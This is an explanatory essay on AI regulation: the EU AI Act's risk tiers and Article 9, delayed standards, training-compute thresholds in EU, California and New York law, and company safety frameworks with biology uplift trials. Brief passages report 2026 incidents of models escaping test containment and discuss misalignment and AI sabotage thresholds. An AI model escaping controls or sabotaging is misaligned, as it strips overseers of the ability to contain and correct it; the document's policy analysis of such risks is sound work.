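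This criticism is fair, but it doesn't quite show that the Act isn't risk-based. In Coglianese's example, the regulator who simply picked the biggest risk was still regulating by risk, despite ignoring the cost of acting. But a law that ignores benefits can't be proportionate, and the Act's preamble commits to proportionate rules. The Act does require the Commission to consider benefits before adding a use to Annex III. Ebers acknowledges this but wants benefits to be a separate test, not one factor among many.

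Ebers has a stronger argument about the evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations when it drafted the Act, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Nobody explained how the criteria for adding a use had applied to the original list. Parliament and the Council then proposed more uses and more bans with little or no justification. Ebers calls the result a largely arbitrary political compromise.

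"Arbitrary" may be too strong, since lawmakers had some cases to go on. Amazon, for instance, had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Such a case shows that a hazard is real, which is a reason to list recruitment, but it doesn't show how often the hazard causes harm or whether recruitment is riskier than the uses lawmakers left off. This also affects future decisions, because the Commission has to compare any new use with the risk of those already listed, and nobody measured that risk.

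Ebers objects that fixed categories include harmless systems and omit dangerous ones. A tool that finds duplicate records or improves somebody's wording can fall under Annex III just because of where people use it. The provider can claim an exemption but must document why the tool is harmless. Health software that is not legally a medical device can fall outside the high-risk tier, even if its bad advice could injure patients. Ebers also notes that the Act does not cover military robots and barely covers self-driving cars. These examples are weaker, because national governments keep control of their own defence and cars have separate safety laws, to which the EU plans to add similar requirements for AI.

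Ebers would prefer to classify systems case by case, but someone would then have to estimate each system's risk, often before anyone had used it. Annex III exists largely because nobody can do that reliably. A list should at least let companies know in advance whether their systems count as high-risk, but this argument is weaker when experienced reviewers can't classify 11 or 40 per cent of the systems they examine.

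Ebers also complains that the Act applies the same duties to predictable, rule-following software as to machine learning. The duties do vary a little. For a system that involves no training, the rules on data quality apply only to the data used for testing, and human oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy. Ebers thinks the Commission could repair much of the Act with this kind of flexibility, using guidelines, technical standards and its power to amend the list.

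### Can a rights violation be a small risk?

A regulator can decide that a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident is acceptable. The Act applies the same reasoning to fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment, which some lawyers think is a mistake. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave accept that violations differ in scale and in how much somebody is to blame, but deny that they can simply be "ranked on a sliding scale from trivial to serious". Ebers agrees, and adds that risk analysis is done for society as a whole, so a benefit to many people can hide a grave wrong to a few. If a CV-screening tool rejects 50 of 10,000 applicants because of their ethnicity, the error rate of 0.5 per cent might look like a good safety record, even though all 50 have suffered discrimination.

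One reply is that the number of violations matters even if each one is equally wrong. An inspector who can visit only one provider should choose the provider whose tool is likely to wrong 50 people over one whose tool is likely to wrong five. Courts also weigh most rights against other interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits that are necessary and proportionate, and only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. But a court asks whether there was a good enough reason to interfere with somebody's right, not whether the number of victims was low.

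Defenders of the Act can also say that the tiers determine only which precautions a provider must take. An applicant whom the tool rejected unlawfully can still go to court under equality or data protection law, even if the provider followed every rule in the Act. This seems to answer the objection to the tiers, but it is a weaker defense of the rule that providers may leave an "acceptable" amount of risk, since it is hard to say how much racial discrimination would be acceptable. Some critics would base regulation on rights instead of risks.

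The prohibited tier comes closest to treating rights as absolute, but even there, one ban depends partly on probability. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. If a provider did not intend its system to do this, the ban applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, explains in its preamble that safeguards can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

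### How much risk Article 9 accepts

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is "technically feasible", and ensure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and for most Annex III systems the company that wants to sell the product makes that judgment first.

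Suppose a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified applicants over 50 and 2 per cent of younger ones. The provider could halve this gap for €50,000 and halve it again for another €1 million. It must pay for both improvements on a strict reading of the Act, because both are technically feasible, but may stop after the first on a proportionate reading.

Ebers supports the proportionate reading, arguing that lawmakers wanted to balance the reduction in risk against its cost rather than eliminate every risk. The wording of Article 9 favours the strict reading, since it puts no limit on cost. Under the strict reading, a provider that has done everything feasible but still faces an unacceptable risk should not sell the product at all. Lawmakers amended many parts of the Act in 2026 but left Article 9 unchanged, so the question will probably go to the courts unless technical standards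 settle it first.

### The missing standards

European product laws often leave the details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary, but authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law, while other companies have to prove their compliance. A standard could define "suitably accurate" in terms that an engineer can test.

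The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards for high-risk AI. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification, which were due by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that many national governments were also behind in setting up authorities to enforce the Act.

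The high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems covered by product safety law. Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to its preamble, lawmakers postponed the duties because the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

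The delay will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. A provider that first sells a CV-screening tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An identical tool that reaches the market a month later must meet all of them. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Most AI products change often, so how long they remain exempt will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

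In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only given itself more time. This is about right for Annex III, whose list of uses did not change. The rules for AI in products changed more. Under the amendments, AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore outside the high-risk tier if a fault would only make people wait longer, but not if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. Providers still have to work out what might go wrong before they know which tier their system is in. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

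The risks that the standards address are hard to measure. An engineer can find out how much weight a lift cable will bear by loading it until it breaks, but to test whether a CV-screening tool is fair, someone must first decide what fairness means, and the usual definitions conflict. The delay in the standards is, on its own, only weak evidence that measurement is the obstacle, since committees often miss deadlines and the national authorities were late for reasons unrelated to measurement.

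If one group of 100 applicants has 50 qualified people and another group of 100 has 20, a perfectly accurate tool would select exactly those 70 people. Its error rate would be zero in both groups, but it would select 50 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. To select the same share of each group and still fill 70 places, it would have to take 35 from each, rejecting 15 qualified people in the first group and accepting 15 unqualified people in the second. In a case like this, a standard can require equal error rates or equal selection rates but not both, and more data about the tool would not help the committee choose between them.

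Standard-writers can avoid the choice by regulating the process. Article 9 already requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. An auditor can easily check whether a provider chose a measure of fairness, set a limit and recorded the result. But the provider would still decide how much unfairness to allow, so two competing CV-screening tools could pass with very different limits.

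Officials might eventually learn which limits were too lax by seeing how tools perform after sale. The Act originally required the Commission to write a common template for providers' monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that providers can adapt the monitoring to their own organisations. This will save providers some work but may make it harder for officials to compare tools' records.

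## Training compute as a measure of risk

A CV-screening tool has a specific purpose, but a large language model has too many possible uses to list. The same model can rank job applicants, mark exams, write malicious code or help a child with fractions, and its developer may not know in advance how customers will use it. Such a model can't be classified under a list of uses like the AI Act's Annex III until somebody builds a product with it.

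The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems into tiers but had no separate rules for the models inside them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and Carey (2025) writes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that products like it nearly derailed the law. Extending the existing tiers to general-purpose models would have worked badly. If lawmakers had called every such model high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, a university would have had the same duties for a small model as OpenAI had for its largest. Putting all the duties on companies that build products with the models would have made those companies responsible for training data they had never seen.

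Lawmakers instead wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Most providers have fairly light duties, such as keeping technical documents and having a copyright policy. Providers of the few models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. To identify these models, lawmakers needed a feature of the model itself, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

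### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

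Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's 10²⁶. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is below both thresholds.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should include only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would mistakenly give six times the threshold.

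Many leading developers keep the figures needed to calculate training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that the most confident estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the most speculative by a factor of 31. Epoch AI, the research group that makes these estimates, sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores. When its researchers tried this on models whose compute they already knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated that training Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

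Regulators therefore depend on what companies tell them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including claims about compute.

### The European presumption

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The FLOP total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

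A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Following a voluntary EU code of practice is one way to meet these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers since 2 August 2026.

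The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model does not present a systemic risk. For example, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run that went badly might submit the model's poor test results. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must have new reasons.

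The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Carey points out that the Act has no rule for weighing these criteria against each other, and that some of them, such as the number of users, are only known once the model is on the market.

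### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the same general threshold but set a lower one for biological models. Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, so the law partly regulates companies instead of models.

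SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm but not for its probability.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says this version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity".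 She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The amended law uses California's definition of a frontier model and, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains, replaces the cost test with California's revenue test. This fixed a weakness, because falling computing prices could have taken developers below the cost threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Once computing became 30 per cent cheaper, a developer could have trained a model of that size without being covered by the law.

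| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

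Under SB 53, a developer cannot exempt its model by showing that it is harmless, and officials cannot add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. But starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as the start of a state-led American approach, since Congress has passed nothing comparable.

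### How many models cross each threshold

When EU lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models had crossed it, including GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

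Nobody seems to have a reliable count for late 2026. On 2 December, Our World in Data gave the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is 94 times the EU threshold. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

The European Commission can raise the threshold, or add others, without a new law. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within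 months. The Commission appears to have made no change by early December.

### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most complete defence of compute thresholds. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they and regulators can know a model's compute in advance, but they can test its capabilities only after training. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can in principle check it against data centre records.

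A compute threshold is also hard to evade, at least by training on less data. To keep its 405-billion-parameter model under 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta would have had to stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of its data, and would have ended up with a worse model. Small developers are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, because 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million on the same assumptions about chips as before.

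Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, and to decide on safeguards by other means. They don't claim that compute measures risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain why in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a proxy for capabilities, so compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". They think the EU mostly uses compute properly.

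Training compute seems a fair filter for the EU to use, because if the threshold catches a harmless model, the provider only pays for some tests that find little. Over-classification does much more harm under the US ban on dangerous pathogen research, because the work cannot go ahead. But a compute threshold is only useful if most dangerous models exceed it, and a provider whose model falls below it has no duty to run the tests that might show the threshold was wrong.

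### The weakening link to capability

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds, arguing that the link between compute and capability is weak and keeps changing, because better data and algorithms let small models overtake larger ones. Heim and Koessler mention her warning that thresholds might soon be obsolete, and much of what has happened since supports her.

Reasoning models are the clearest example of how performance can improve without more training compute. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. These models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they use more computation per question. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer and a hundred times as many for a 50,000-token one. A model trained to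 reason is much more likely to solve a hard problem in mathematics or programming with the longer answer, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

The laws count the extra training that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation it uses afterwards. The extra training can take little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Its total training compute was probably less than half the EU threshold. Under the Act's definition, a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities, but the presumption did not cover R1, so the Commission would have had to designate it. Epoch AI does not estimate the compute of reasoning models from their test scores, because the old relationship between compute and scores may not hold for these models.

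Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and risk. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce examples and trains a smaller "student" on them. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ operations. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on those and 9 trillion other tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 15 times that total. Unless regulators also count the teacher's training, the student can gain much of the teacher's ability and stay in the less strictly regulated tier.

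New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if more than $5 million was spent on computing. The state has since adopted California's definition, which has no such clause.

### Falling costs

Compute thresholds will keep working only if the compute needed for a given ability does not fall too fast. The best recent evidence is about a related quantity, the cost of running a model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75 per cent score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost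 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of running a model that reaches a given score falls 13-fold a year partly because of cheaper chips and price competition, which don't change the number of operations needed for training. Training compute for the same score therefore can't be assumed to fall as fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to separate the causes and attributes a roughly threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. That estimate is also based on the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training.

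Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices than Roodman did. Adjusted for quality, the prices that AI companies posted fell by about half each year in 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Zhu followed prices across the market, while Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score. Someone who wants a dangerous ability needs only one cheap model that has it, so Roodman's measure is more relevant to regulators. Zhu also found that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the result considerably, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single rate.

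### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Nearly everyone agrees that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is out of date, but the evidence could support either raising or lowering it, depending on what the threshold is for.

If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the Act's definition implies, it should rise over time. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A threshold that grew at that rate would have risen from 10²⁵ in late 2023 to about 8 × 10²⁶ three years later.

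If the threshold is meant to identify models with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall over time, because developers learn to produce the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, matching the ability of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,000.

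Lowering the threshold would also make it a poor filter. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably crossed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, and most of them were surely harmless. Few people would want to regulate every model as capable as the best of 2023, since such models have been in use for years. An ability that first appears in a very large model is harder to deal with. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. At the same rate of improvement, developers could train a model with that ability using less than 10²⁶ FLOP about a year and a half later, and less than 10²⁵ by 2030, which would put it below all three thresholds.

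This suggests that training compute is a reasonable way to find models that can do something new, but a poor way to track that ability once it has spread. The EU's threshold is now too low to single out models with new abilities, and any threshold meant to track abilities that have already spread would soon be out of date.

### What "systemic risk" stands for

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system will break down, typically because one bank's failure brings down others. The AI Act uses the term differently, and so broadly that almost any large harm from AI could qualify. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and able to spread widely through the products built on the model. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security,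 fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

Carey argues that the term "systemic risk" works as "a proxy for uncertainty" rather than a measure of risk. Nobody knew what general-purpose models might do, so lawmakers gave their uncertainty a legal name and attached duties to it. The definition of the tier is also circular, since a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, whatever those can do. This standard could include models that are fairly safe and miss less advanced ones that are dangerous. The Act's rules for AI systems have several tiers, but a general-purpose model either poses systemic risk or doesn't, which leaves little room for duties in proportion to the danger.

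Carey uses an example from fisheries to show what can happen when lawmakers write an uncertain theory into law. EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned catching the largest fish, because removing them left a poorer genetic stock to breed from. The rules were easy to check and the nets met them, but the biology behind them may have been wrong.

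This describes the Act persuasively, but it is less clearly the objection that Carey takes it to be. In Stirling's terms, regulators are most likely to face ignorance with the largest new models, because nobody has yet had a chance to see what such models do. Requiring their developers to look for problems is sensible, and doesn't depend on estimating a probability. A more honest name for the tier would be something like "insufficiently understood", but the duties would be much the same. The objection is stronger against a fixed threshold. A model at 10²⁵ FLOP was unfamiliar in 2023 and is ordinary now, so reaching that threshold no longer indicates even that a model is poorly understood.

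The tier has already had some practical use. After incidents in 2026 in which AI models escaped the controls on their tests, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for every instance in which a model had breached containment, and what they had changed as a result. The independent scientists the Commission appointed in June contributed questions, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Whether the threshold was 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ hardly mattered here, because the leading companies' largest models would probably exceed either. The exact figure matters much more to a European start-up deciding whether to train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 2 × 10²⁵.

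Carey also objects that the heavy duties fall on the model's provider, while a company that builds a product with the model has mainly transparency duties unless the product is on the high-risk list. If millions of people relied on a chatbot for political news and it misled them, the harm could be as systemic as any the Act describes. But if the company running the chatbot used someone else's model, it would have no duty under this chapter of the Act to assess the chatbot's effect on an election.

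## Capability thresholds for frontier AI models

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine, but somebody still has to find out what those models can do. The leading AI companies do this under policies they wrote themselves, usually called safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. It commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has one of these abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls these frameworks a foundation for the EU AI Act and for the California and New York laws on frontier models.

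### Three frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched model capabilities to safeguards, much as biosafety levels match pathogens to laboratory precautions. Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, no longer contains that general promise. It has four thresholds, which cover AI systems that could:

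- significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- replace the world-class specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind;
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, because people rely on them heavily and give them wide access;
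- fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, especially in AI itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and gives each two thresholds. A model rated "High" could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" one could open a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds meant to give staff time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level.

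| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| At a threshold | Planned safeguards and published risk reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A written case that the model is safe enough to release |
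| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The safeguards are of two main kinds. Some limit what customers can get from a model. For example, separate programs check questions and answers for content about weapons, though the company lets vetted scientists get answers that would otherwise be blocked. Others protect the model's weights, or parameters, from theft, because a thief could run the model without any checks.

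In all three companies, employees decide whether a model the company wants to sell has crossed a threshold. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already causing much of the danger.

### Ability is not risk

A capability threshold is based on the hazard a model's abilities pose, regardless of how many people would misuse them or how often they would succeed. A risk threshold would limit the probability and severity of harm, as standards in some other industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites an American aviation standard under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death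 from any one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Suppose that each year one user in 100 million would try to make a weapon with a model's help, and that one in 50 of those would succeed. If 10 million people use the model, the annual chance of an attack is about one in 500. If the company releases it to only 10,000 ordinary users, the chance is about one in 500,000. The model crosses the same capability threshold in both cases, but a risk threshold of one in 10,000 per year would allow only the smaller release.

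Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds better in principle but too hard to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate figures like "one in 50". They advise companies to decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. When they wrote in 2024, companies did not appear to have set limits on risk.

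Anthropic has since begun to publish reports that assess risk as well as ability, mostly in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can assign different probabilities to such phrases, a weakness that risk matrices share. If one reader takes the two phrases to mean 1 per cent and 60 per cent, the chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail is 0.4 per cent. If another takes them to mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, the chance is about 2.3 per cent, nearly six times as high.

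### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It announced that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could help a beginner make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

This was enough because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. Staff now had to make a case that a model was well short of each threshold, and could no longer rely on a fixed set of tests, which Anthropic said might miss new dangers or signal danger too early. This put the burden of proof on the company, so the stricter tier applied when it was uncertain.

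The rule makes sense when one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other. If the safeguards were unnecessary, some biologists' harmless questions would be refused and Anthropic would spend more on computing and security, but it could remove the safeguards later. If they were necessary and Anthropic had left them off, it might not have discovered the mistake until an attack occurred.

OpenAI reasoned similarly that summer when it rated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the web, High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner do severe harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that by December OpenAI was preparing for each new model as if it might be High for hacking too.

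A company that must show a model lacks an ability needs to test it thoroughly, because a model can fail a test for reasons that would not stop a determined user. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not allowed for repeated attempts or let the model reason step by step.

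### Do models help beginners in biology?

The weapons thresholds depend on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing a group that has a language model and the internet with a group that has only the internet.

Early trials found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work with or without GPT-4 on written questions about making a biological threat. Average accuracy scores with the model were higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton,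 Lucas and Guest of RAND asked small teams to plan an attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model.

Anthropic's own trial, before the ASL-3 decision, gave a different result. Groups of roughly ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts gave an average score of about 25 per cent to plans by people with only the internet, and about 63 per cent to plans by people who also had Claude Opus 4. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, but the difference helps explain why Anthropic no longer felt able to rule the ability out.

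Even with a plan for a weapon, beginners may struggle most with the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants carried out harmless tasks, such as growing cells, that resemble parts of producing a virus. Of those with a model, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

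Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a moderate difference in completion. The model users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a further analysis, the researchers estimated that using a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models hindered people, to 2.62, which would mean they helped considerably. If a 1.4-fold advantage applied independently to each of the five tasks, it would make completing all five more than five times as likely, but the completion rates show no such increase.

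Language models give beginners a much larger advantage on work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible.

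Together, the trials suggest that the models of mid-2025 greatly improved beginners' performance on written tasks but did not clearly improve their laboratory work. If so, Anthropic may have classified Claude Opus 4 as riskier than it was. It could not have known this in May 2025, because the laboratory trial had not begun. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the companies had newer models, and a trial of those would have taken many more months.

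### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to give warning of a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Progress might become so fast that new dangers appear before anyone has prepared for them. A company would cross this threshold gradually, so the threshold must be defined precisely enough for the company to tell when it has crossed it.

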